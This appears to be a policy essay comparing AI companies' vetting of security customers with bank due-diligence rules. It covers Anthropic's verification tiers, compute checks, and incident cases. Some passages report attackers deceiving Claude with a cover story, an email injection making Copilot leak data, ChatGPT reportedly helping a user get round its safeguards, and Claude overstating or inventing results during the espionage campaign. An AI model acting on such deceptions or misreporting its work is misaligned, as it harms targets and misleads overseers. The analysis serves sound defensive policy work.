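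The expansion merged two programmes that Anthropic had run for about six months, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Through Project Glasswing, organisations that secure critical software had access to Claude Mythos, Anthropic's most capable models for cyber work. The original Cyber Verification Program had relaxed the safeguards on other Claude models for vetted security teams.

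Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, sets out the new tiers:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations authorised to test critical systems |
| What it unlocks | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | The same for systems such as power grids, and research into the most severe techniques |
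| What Anthropic checks | Identity and a description of the work | Also evidence of the team's expertise | An in-depth review together with the US government |
| Security the customer must confirm | Sign-in with a second proof of identity; access keys replaced weekly | Stronger sign-in, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Also a single company login and protection against malicious software on every device |
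| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions | Required, with some exemptions |

Anthropic requires an individual to show a physical passport, driving licence or identity card, not a photocopy, and may require a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number.

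For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for evidence of a professional record. A testing firm can show that it holds a recognised accreditation, or that a public database credits it with discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with recognised certificates
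- a client reference, test report or contract document from the past 12 months, with confidential details removed

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and says that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough. A bank applies the same reasoning when it downloads a company's register entry instead of relying on a photocopy supplied by the customer.

The customer itself confirms that it has the security controls. A careless firm could confirm controls it lacks, but Anthropic can check some settings. In Anthropic's console for business customers, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. If an organisation exceeds its user limit at one of the two higher tiers, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

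A firm that wants to use Claude on its clients' systems needs a separate approval for each service. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only finished work, such as a report. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let clients give the model instructions, presumably because it would have checked the firm but not the person typing. A bank faces a similar problem when it holds an account for a foreign bank, because the payments come from customers it has not checked itself.

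Under an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may reject an organisation if its main business is not cyber defence or if Anthropic cannot confirm its identity. Anthropic also considers whether someone could divert the capabilities, or whether a government could compel the organisation to hand over its access. It is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An honest company could fail on several of these grounds because of where it is based or whom it works for, and no documents could fix that. A rejected organisation can apply again after seven days.

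Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access without requiring new approval for the models they already used. This was convenient, and Anthropic already knew these organisations. But FATF expects banks to review existing customers according to risk, and by that standard the members with the fewest restrictions would be among the first to be reviewed.

### What the tiers block

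Anthropic tested the safeguards with CyScenarioBench, a set of ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each challenge under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results for ordinary users and the first two tiers, and ETV Bharat adds the result without safeguards:

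| Safeguards | Attempts blocked | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | None |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| Red Team Access | None | 34 of 50 (68%) |
| None, which represents Specialized Access | None | 67.6% |

As at OpenAI, the large step is from the defensive to the offensive level. On these tasks, Specialized Access would give a criminal no advantage over Red Team Access, though Anthropic still blocks some actions at the Red Team tier, such as deploying ransomware. Preventing misuse therefore depends mostly on the checks for Red Team Access, where a small firm can qualify with two certified testers and one recent reference.

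The perfect score for ordinary users doesn't show that the safeguards block every attempt. If they let through 5% of such attempts, Anthropic would have had about an 8% chance of seeing none succeed in 50 independent attempts. The 50 attempts were five tries at each of ten challenges, so they were probably not fully independent. A determined attacker can also reword a request far more than five times.

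Wrongly refusing a defender is also harmful, because the defender may leave flaws open that an attacker could find. Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July 2026, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software by October. More than 33,000 of them are rated critical or high severity. The partners' total is rough because it combines 33 reports from organisations that classified their findings differently.

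### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 the US government issued a directive on foreign nationals' access to two Claude models. Anthropic reportedly shut off both models for everyone because it could not verify its users' nationality. If so, an ordinary identity check might not have helped much, because a foreign national can hold an American driving licence, which Anthropic accepts in its verification programme. Anthropic may also know that a customer is a company registered in Delaware without knowing the nationality of the 400 employees who use its account. Bank rules on listed countries are easier to apply in this respect, because they usually depend on where a customer lives or is incorporated.

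### How the tiers compare with bank checks

Ordinary use of ChatGPT or Claude without an identity check is closer to the EU's anonymous prepaid card than to simplified due diligence. The card issuer does not know the buyer but limits what the card can do, and the AI company similarly relies on refusals to limit what the user can do. Daybreak Blue and Defense Access are closer to standard due diligence, since the company establishes who the customer is and what the work is for, then monitors the work. The offensive levels add checks, as enhanced due diligence does.

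Neither company's published requirements include tracing an applicant's beneficial owners, though both companies may do so in practice. If a criminal group bought a small testing firm through a holding company and kept its two certified testers, the firm's name, registration and references would all be genuine. A bank that followed FATF's three-step test would look for the people behind the holding company.

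OpenAI and Anthropic also disclose no error rates for their vetting. Their test results show how often the safeguards stop a request, not how often staff approve the wrong applicant. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a defensive tier and 20 of them are criminals. If the checks catch 80% of the criminals and wrongly refuse 5% of the honest applicants, the company lets in four criminals and turns away 99 honest people. Of its 115 refusals, 86% are mistakes. The company may hear from some of the 99, but it will learn about the four only if its monitoring catches them. Banks don't usually publish such figures either, but a supervisor can inspect their files, as the FSA did before its 2011 report.

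| Bank check | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No identification, under an exemption for low risk | Ordinary use with the usual refusals | Ordinary use with the usual refusals |
| Simplified due diligence | Organisation verification comes closest | Identity checks on some users come closest |
| Standard due diligence | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
| Enhanced due diligence | Daybreak Red, with a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Red Team Access and Specialized Access |
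| Beneficial owners | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Source of funds and source of wealth | No counterpart | No counterpart; proof of past security work comes closest |
| Senior management approval | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; the US government takes part in reviews for Specialized Access |
| No bank counterpart | Monitoring of the model's own behaviour | Government review of individual applicants |
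| Criminals approved and honest applicants refused | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

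## What could trigger closer checks on AI access

OpenAI and Anthropic most closely check customers who ask for help breaking into computer systems. The companies chose that trigger themselves, and others are possible. Most of a bank's triggers are customer-based, meaning they depend on who the customer is or how they behave. A capability-based trigger depends on what the model or the form of access can do, whoever uses it, much as private banking carries risk whoever the client is. Capability-based triggers are likely to matter more for AI, because an AI company can test its own model but knows very little about most of its users.

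### The four triggers of Recommendation 10

A bank must carry out checks when it opens an account. If AI companies did the same, people would have to show a passport before asking even a harmless question. A new bank account can usually receive a large payment on its first day, but a new AI account is still subject to the usual refusals, so the closer equivalent is the moment when a customer signs a business contract or asks for something that ordinary users cannot have. Anthropic's identity checks of April 2026 partly work this way. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* (2026), users may have to verify their identity to use certain advanced capabilities, although a routine check of the platform can also prompt the request.

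Banks use a threshold in euros for one-off transactions, and an AI company could set a similar threshold for spending. Suppose it checks anyone who spends more than $5,000 a month, and a group that runs fake social media profiles spends $1,800 on each of three accounts. The total is $5,400, so the company should check the group if it can connect the accounts, for example through a shared payment card. If the group splits its spending across three AI companies, none of them sees more than $1,800. Spending is also a poor measure of danger. A translation agency can spend $50,000 a month harmlessly, while a program that breaks into a hospital's database might cost a few dollars to write. A usage threshold therefore suits only harms that need volume, such as mass fraud or the training of a large model.

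Suspicion should trigger checks at any level of use, as it does at a bank. However, it is harder for an AI company to tell whether a single request is suspicious, because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing. The company usually needs other information about the user, such as their earlier requests.

The last trigger is doubt about identity data. An AI company might have reason to doubt a testing firm's identity if the companies register shows that the firm has closed, or if its account moves overnight to devices in another country. The AI company should then verify the firm again before continuing its restricted access, because the firm may have sold or lent its account.

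### The RUSI matrix

The four triggers show when to check, but not which forms of access should get the closest checks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, helps with the second question. It draws on 39 experts and three workshops to rank the forms of access that AI companies give to independent evaluators, who test models for dangerous behaviour. The study did not cover customers, but evaluators, like customers, are outsiders whom the company has to trust with something sensitive.

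An evaluator can have one of three levels of access to an AI model. With black-box access, the evaluator can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some control or insight, such as the right to fine-tune the model. White-box access includes the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's involvement.

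The matrix rates each type of access against eight risks. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access helps considerably, and "low" that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing its safeguards | Use in a real attack |
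|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending requests | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals, including weights | High | – | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the model, including by fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | High |
| Tools and connections to other systems | – | – | Medium | – |
| The computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the right to change a model carries the most risk overall. For customers, their "medium" rating for using weights in a real attack looks too low, because someone who has copied the weights can fine-tune the copy and so, in effect, also has the right to change the model. The blank entry for using tools in an attack is also hard to apply to customers, since a hacker would want an agent that can run programs and reach other computers.

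These differences probably come from the matrix's purpose, which is mainly to protect a developer's model from evaluators and from people who steal evaluators' credentials, whereas customer checks are mainly meant to protect third parties. The ratings are also expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Google, which sells closed models, supported the project.

### Seven capability-based triggers

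Besides having a high rating, a good trigger must be visible to the company before any harm is done. A check is of little use if criminals can easily avoid it or if the answers reveal nothing relevant.

| Trigger | Can the provider see it in advance? | How could a customer avoid it? | What could a check establish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model above a stated danger threshold | Yes, if its tests are sound | Use a slightly weaker model | Who the customer is and why it needs this model |
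| Reduced refusals | Yes, because it grants them | Trick the ordinary model into answering | Whether the customer has permission for the work |
| Fine-tuning rights | Yes, and it can inspect the data | Fine-tune an open-weight model | What the customer wants to change |
| Possession of weights | Only until it hands them over | Find a leaked copy | Whether the customer can keep them secure |
| Long-running agents with tools | Partly | Build the agent outside the provider's systems | What the agent can reach and who supervises it |
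| No data retention | Yes, because it is in the contract | Run an open-weight model privately | Why the customer needs it |
| Large-scale compute | Usually, because large orders need negotiation | Split the order between providers | Who the customer is, but hardly what it is computing |

**Danger thresholds.** A threshold is only as reliable as the tests used to apply it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that many tests use harmless substitutes for the real task and that results vary with the software around the model. A model could therefore stay below the threshold in the company's tests and exceed it a month later, when a customer writes better software for it. The commentary also raises the questions of who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what an excluded customer can do about it. An American executive order of June 2026 on government previews of new models uses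 a classified threshold. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to aim just below the threshold, but it also makes mistakes almost impossible to challenge.

**Reduced refusals** are the best single trigger for security work. The company decides when to grant this access, and OpenAI's figures for its offensive level show how much difference it can make. A check can also settle the fairly precise question of whether the owner of the target system has agreed to the test.

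**Fine-tuning.** A user who tricks a model into answering affects one conversation, but fine-tuning changes the model for everyone who uses that version. The company can inspect the training data and test the finished model, which gives it better evidence than the customer's description of the project. Customers can avoid this check mainly by fine-tuning an open-weight model instead. The creator of WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals in 2023, said he had built it by fine-tuning the open model GPT-J on data about malicious software.

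**Weights.** A company that shares a model's weights has only one chance to check each recipient, because it cannot take the weights back. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers it had approved, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Even if Meta knew who every recipient was, it also needed to know whether each of them could protect the files, since one leak was enough to make the model public. If a company publishes the weights itself, it has no customer to check.

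**Agents.** A provider can see when a customer uses an agent that the provider hosts, but it sees much less when the customer's own software sends a series of ordinary requests and acts on the answers. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model and the group's own software to automate most of an operation against about 30 targets in late 2025. An honest customer's agent can also cause harm. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data. An identity check on the Copilot user would not have prevented this, so a check on agents should focus on which systems they can reach and who can stop them.

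**Data retention.** A request for no data retention is weak evidence of bad intent, since hospitals and law firms have good reasons to ask. But the AI company will have fewer records to examine later, so it should find out more about the customer at the start or require a substitute, such as OpenAI's automated warning system. This trigger is most useful when combined with another. The request presents little risk when it comes from a hospital that wants help with patient letters, but much more when it comes from a new testing firm that wants help with exploits.

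### Checks on rented computing power

Large-scale compute is the remaining trigger, and the one governments have pursued furthest. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that the US government require firms that rent out these chips to apply bank-style checks to their largest customers.

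A provider bills by the hour for each chip, so it can work out how much computation a customer has bought without looking at the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggested starting checks at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, which would have affected only a handful of developers. The provider would verify the customer and its beneficial owners, ask what the computing power was for, and report customers that matched a high-risk profile to the government. An unclear source of funding or a request for much more computing power than leading models normally need would count towards that profile.

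The provider would receive warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold and would cut off a customer that reached it without passing the checks. If the threshold was 20 million chip-hours, the warnings would come at 10 million and 16 million. A developer that rented 9 million from each of three providers would have 27 million without setting off any warning. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to compare customers, using a technique that reveals only the names two lists have in common. They also thought few developers would want to split their work, because training runs best on one large group of closely connected chips.

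They acknowledged that a provider cannot easily verify what a customer is computing, especially if the provider sells "confidential computing", which is designed to hide the customer's work from it. They also acknowledged that some models that raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons need far less computing power than the threshold.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a broader rule, based on an executive order that President Trump signed in 2021 to combat malicious hacking. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify their customers' identities and, according to the National Law Review, to report foreigners they knew to be training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the department left the technical definition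 of such a model for later, so companies could not tell which customers they would have to report. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group, objected that the range of services covered made little sense and that the proposal did not explain what a "risk-based" programme would require.

The Department of Commerce does not seem to have finalised the rule. AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, lists it as a proposal, but the archive's copy dates from March 2025 and carries a warning that it may be out of date.

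In November 2026 the United States adopted a narrower measure through its export controls. The announcement from the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026), says that the rule should stop foreign companies from getting round restrictions on advanced chips by using them remotely in third countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows a data centre will provide more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. That limit is equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips rated at about 15,800 units each.

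This trigger depends on both capability and the customer's status. A French company can rent 5,000 chips, or a Chinese company 100, without bringing the data centre under this licence requirement. Linked data centres count as one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes a data centre's refusal to provide information about its customers as a warning sign for the supplier, and Katten says the supplier is then presumed to know of a prohibited use. Similarly, a bank that cannot complete its checks has to turn the customer away.

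The limit applies to computing power at any one time, whereas Egan and Heim would have added up computation over the whole project. Suppose one Chinese company rents 500 H100 chips for a year and another rents 5,000 for a week. Only the second exceeds the limit, even though the first uses about 4.4 million chip-hours, more than five times the second's 840,000. A developer could therefore avoid triggering the licence requirement by renting fewer chips for longer.

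The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), but it may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously told cloud companies that renting out computing power was not subject to export rules, and had asked Congress for a new law on the subject. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also removed an export control on model weights that the government had already said it would not enforce. American export policy has therefore moved away from model weights and towards computing power as a trigger.

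### Customer, capability or both

Triggers based on who the customer is are harder to apply in AI than in banking. A bank has already identified its account holders, so it can check which of them are politically exposed persons. An AI company that knows only an email address and a payment card would have to check who a user is before it could tell whether that user needed closer checks. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of a company that should help a genuine security firm find flaws at a bank but refuse an unknown organisation in North Korea. That organisation would probably give a false location, such as Singapore.

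Capability-based triggers avoid this problem because the company can see what a customer is asking for. They also reduce the number of people to check. Suppose a service has 10 million users, of whom 1,000 want to carry out a serious attack. A ten-minute check on everyone would take about 1.7 million hours, or 1,700 hours for each dangerous user. If 5,000 users apply for reduced refusals and 50 of them are dangerous, a five-hour check on each applicant would take 25,000 hours, or 500 for each dangerous applicant. The other 950 dangerous users would still face ordinary refusals, so this approach depends on those refusals working reasonably well.

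A purely capability-based rule is wasteful in a different way, because a famous university and a three-week-old company have to supply the same papers. A combined rule can let the type of access decide whether to make closer checks and let the customer's circumstances decide what they should cover. Suspicion and sanctions would still apply at every level. The three rules would treat these invented applicants very differently:

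| Applicant | Customer-based rule | Capability-based rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena, who wants help with letters and recipes | Closer checks, because she hides her location and pays with a prepaid card | No closer checks | No closer checks |
| Harrow Testing, a security firm that wants reduced refusals | Ordinary checks, because it is a registered company with no obvious problems | Closer checks on its expertise and its work | The same, plus its owners, because it has recently changed hands |
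| A university laboratory that wants to fine-tune a biology model | Light checks, because it is part of a public body | The full set of closer checks | Light checks on the university's identity and close checks on the project |

Lena hides her location for privacy, and doing so gives her no special abilities. A customer-based rule would require her to send in her passport to get a soup recipe. Under the other two rules, the company would rely on the model's refusals.

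Harrow Testing has 12 employees, two certified testers and a good client reference, but it was sold in the spring. A form that covers only expertise would not reveal the new owners. Under the combined rule, the sale is a reason to find out who now controls the firm and to confirm with one of its clients that they have ordered a test.

The laboratory wants to adapt a model that predicts how changes to a virus affect its ability to infect cells. It hopes to design a better vaccine, but the same predictions might help someone make the virus more dangerous. The project needs so little computing power that it would fall below a compute threshold. The provider can confirm in minutes that the university exists, but this gives it no information about the visiting researcher who will run the project. FATF similarly warns banks that a customer who is easy to identify may still need close monitoring.

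The provider should therefore ask who will have access, what data the laboratory will use and whether the university's biosafety committee has approved the work. It could also run the fine-tuning on its own machines and end access when the project finishes. Hurel and colleagues recommend similar controls for evaluators. If the laboratory uses an open-weight model instead, no provider can ask these questions, and the university's committee may be the only body that asks them.

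### The Cato Institute's objections

In November 2026 the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argued that governments should be very reluctant to require customer checks for AI. It accepted such checks where a company gives a few partners early access to its most capable models, but objected to broader duties.

One objection is that the triggers would be vague. If a law covered "cyber-related activity", it could include the routine installation of security updates, and companies that feared a penalty would flag every doubtful case. This is a good objection to triggers based on the subject of a conversation, but it is much weaker against a trigger such as reduced refusals, because the company either grants them or does not.

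Cato also doubts that the checks would catch criminals, because honest firms will describe their work truthfully and criminals will lie. The system will therefore "filter for candor, more so than criminality." This is largely true of a questionnaire, but a check that relies on independent evidence, such as a client's confirmation, is harder to defeat.

Criminals can also avoid the checks by spreading their work over several accounts and providers or by using open-weight models. Cato thinks this is cheaper than splitting up cash deposits and much harder to spot. How strong this objection is depends on how good the alternatives are. According to RUSI, open-weight models have sharply narrowed the gap in cyber skills, but closed models still have an advantage in the hardest work. Checks make sense while that advantage lasts and should end when it disappears. BlueDot similarly suggests that companies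 could release a capability more widely once society has adapted to it.

The privacy objection is harder to answer. A security firm's records could reveal flaws its clients haven't fixed, and the records of thousands of firms would give a thief a list of targets. Cato adds that researchers and journalists may stop asking how attacks work if they think the government might read their questions. A company can reduce the danger by storing identity documents separately from conversations. Anthropic, for example, leaves ID images and selfies with Persona, the firm that runs its checks. But this only moves some of the risk to Persona, and a legal duty to keep conversations for years would undo much of the benefit. The best protection is not to identify ordinary users, which a capability-based trigger would allow.

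Cato would rather see tougher penalties, better-funded investigators and stronger security practices tried first. Better security would help whether or not companies check their customers. Tougher penalties would do less against attackers abroad, and Cato itself says that American subpoenas have little effect in some countries.

Cato reports that in one year American banks spent $59 billion on compliance and filed 28 million reports, which led to only 275 investigations by the tax authority, or about one for every 100,000 reports. Other agencies also use the reports, so the true yield must be higher. Cato's cost argument is stronger for small companies, because a start-up may struggle to pay for checks that OpenAI could easily afford. That is another reason to limit the checks to a few kinds of access.

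### What a benchmark could prove in court

Suppose criminals shut down a hospital's computers using a model with reduced refusals. A patient whose operation is delayed suffers lasting harm and sues the AI company for negligence. By then, a written industry standard calls for confirmation from a client before anyone receives this access, and the company did not ask for that confirmation.

The standard would help the patient show that the industry had foreseen this kind of misuse and that the precaution was practical, because competitors were taking it. If the company had promised the same check in its own policy, its failure to keep that promise would also be useful evidence, although a company's policy does not by itself define reasonable care.

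She would still have to persuade the court that the company owed her a duty, and courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for a crime someone else chose to commit. She would also have to show that the missing check made a difference. If the criminals had bought a genuine testing firm with a genuine client, they might have passed the check. The company could argue that the criminals would have used an open-weight model if it had refused them access.

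Following the standard would not guarantee that the company won, either. If its staff had ignored a specific warning about this customer, a completed form would be a poor defence. FATF's Recommendations would probably carry less weight than a standard written for AI, because they deal with the movement of money and do not apply to AI companies as such.

Congress may change what people harmed by AI systems have to prove when they sue the developers. According to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, a House Democrat floated a draft bill in October 2026 that would make such suits easier. Greater liability would give companies a reason to check more carefully, but it might also lead them to publish vaguer policies, since a precise promise is easier to use against them.

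## Monitoring, suspending and reporting AI accounts

Harrow Testing might describe its work truthfully when it applies for reduced refusals, then use that access for something else. A bank would have to review such a customer and report any suspicion of crime. AI companies also monitor accounts, close them and sometimes contact the police, but they mostly decide for themselves when to do so. In 2025 Anthropic made these decisions about a group of spies, and OpenAI made them about a teenager who later killed eight people.

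### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected the Chinese state-sponsored hacking operation that RUSI cites. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into the systems of targets including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded. The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences.

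They gave this explanation to the model, and Anthropic mentions no statement of purpose that its staff had collected and checked. Anthropic did not yet have a verification programme for security firms. If Harrow had told Anthropic that four of its staff would test two hospital networks in England, an attack on a chemical company abroad would immediately contradict Harrow's file.

Such a mismatch may be innocent, for example if Harrow won a new client and forgot to mention it. Anthropic could apply its ordinary refusals to the account again until Harrow sent the new contract. An honest firm would lose a day or two of work, much less than it would lose under a permanent ban.

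Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The group's use of Claude peaked at several operations a second. Even two a second is 7,200 an hour, which would take a person typing one request a minute 120 hours. But speed is weak evidence of bad intent, since honest testers also use automated tools. To tell attackers from honest testers, Anthropic would have to know whether the target's owner had agreed to the test.

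Anthropic investigated for ten days. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate, and shared information with authorities it does not name. The investigators could not rely on Claude's records without checking them, because the model often overstated its results and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained login details that did not work. If Anthropic had reported every break-in Claude claimed, some organisations would have searched for intruders who had never got in.

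A banned user learns that the company has noticed something. The police sometimes prefer a suspect's bank account to stay open to avoid this, but during a break-in the victim may lose more data each day the accounts stay open, so banning them at once was probably right. The bans did not stop the group from using another company's model, where Anthropic could not see its activity. Anthropic also does not say how long the group had been active before it was detected, which outsiders would need to know to judge how well the monitoring worked.

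### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and shot herself.

OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canadian ministers that an automated system had flagged the account. Human reviewers then considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

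The reviewers' assessment of the account is disputed. ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says employees discussed whether to tell the police. According to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), the people suing OpenAI claim that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI maintains that the case did not meet its threshold.

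Van Rootselaar had a second account. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who return, but the company found this account only after her name became public. Verified names might have let it connect the two accounts earlier, but it would have had to collect identity documents from hundreds of millions of people to be sure of having hers.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting. The provincial government says that OpenAI met its officials the day after the shooting, at a prearranged meeting, and did not mention the account. A day later, according to Seek Your Sounds, the company asked the province for the RCMP's contact details, whereas a bank knows in advance where to send a report.

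### What OpenAI changed

In a letter dated 26 February, O'Leary said that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. It can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks on the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems.

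Some of this work began several months before the letter, so probably before the shooting. O'Leary does not mention any review of accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria. OpenAI could have started such a review with the accounts it had banned for violence, much as a bank reviews its riskiest existing customers first.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

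### The lawsuits

By November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs include survivors, victims' families, the province and the local school district. OpenAI and Altman have asked the judge to dismiss the suits, and Infobae reports these arguments:

- The US Constitution's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots.
- OpenAI had no duty to warn the police. California law can require a psychotherapist to protect someone a patient has threatened, but neither OpenAI nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.
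- ChatGPT is an online service that keeps changing, so the law on defective products does not apply to it.
- Use of the account fell from about 30 messages a day to about three from November 2025, and none of its more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school.

The last argument matters because a court may ask whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. The messages sent after June must have come from an account other than the banned one, so they are weak evidence of what the reviewers knew when they decided against a referral.

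The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had discussed a classroom shooting with Van Rootselaar and helped her get round its safeguards, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). The magazine's report could be true even if no message mentioned her school. OpenAI wants to keep the full history sealed to protect the police investigation. The province and the school district object that this would hide more than 29,000 messages, and propose blacking out only the sensitive parts. On 17 December the judge is due to hear requests from the Wall Street Journal's publisher to open the records and from OpenAI to move the case to British Columbia.

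British Columbia's privacy commissioner has also ordered OpenAI to produce documents about its policies and the shooter's use of its services. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

No court has yet decided whether OpenAI should have called the police. Even if it should have, the plaintiffs may struggle to show that a call in June 2025 would have prevented an attack almost eight months later.

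### What the law requires

Some general laws on online services already require or permit reporting. Canada requires internet services to report child sexual abuse material. In the EU, a hosting service must inform the authorities if it learns of a suspected crime that threatens someone's life or safety. US federal law allows, but does not require, a communications provider to disclose messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Legislators wrote the EU and US rules with other services in mind, and it is not settled how far they cover chatbots.

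Canada is considering rules written for chatbots. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to issue guidelines on when a company should notify the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is a lower threshold than the "credible and imminent planning" OpenAI looked for in 2025. Geist (2026) reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the bill was still before a parliamentary committee in November 2026.

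| Step | Bank | What Anthropic and OpenAI did | Chatbot rules in Bill C-34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared purpose on file | Required | Neither describes one for these accounts | Not required |
| Review | Required throughout the relationship | Both investigated after detecting a problem | No duty to search for harmful content |
| Suspension | Required if the bank cannot complete its checks | Both banned accounts | The chatbot must interrupt a user who expresses an intention to kill and direct them to human help; no duty to close the account |
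| Report to a named authority | Required on suspicion, to the financial intelligence unit | Anthropic told unnamed authorities; OpenAI told the RCMP only after the shooting | Guidelines on when to notify the RCMP |
| Confidentiality | The bank must not reveal the report | Neither describes a rule against telling the user | No ban on telling the user about a report |
| Protection for the reporter | Covers reports made in good faith | Neither describes any | None stated |

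The guidelines would set out when a company should report, but would not require it to. A chatbot company would have to give the Commission any criteria it has for notifying the police, along with the number of notifications, the agencies it notified and the circumstances. It would publish this information, except the circumstances and anything else that could harm an investigation.

Companies would not have to search for dangerous content, so a company that searched less would find less to report. Lawsuits could also discourage companies from searching if courts held them liable only for what their reviewers had seen. A bank can avoid such knowledge less easily because it must monitor its customers as well as report them.

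The bill forbids social media companies to tell a user about a police report when explaining what they did about flagged content. Its chatbot rules contain no such ban, and they don't expressly protect companies from lawsuits over honest reports. Without that protection, victims might sue an AI company for not reporting a user, and an innocent user might sue it for making a report. The bill lets employees complain to the Commission and ask it to keep their names confidential, which might help a reviewer whose managers had rejected a warning.

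The bill's guidelines on notifying the police would not cover espionage that only steals data. It is also uncertain which AI tools the bill covers. A service must be able to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?* calls this requirement the least certain part of the definition. ChatGPT and Claude meet the other parts, but a coding tool like the one the spies used might fall outside the definition.

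British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, wants the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies are clearly accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted by CityNews, thinks that existing offences and Bill C-34 would be enough.

### Whether companies should have to report

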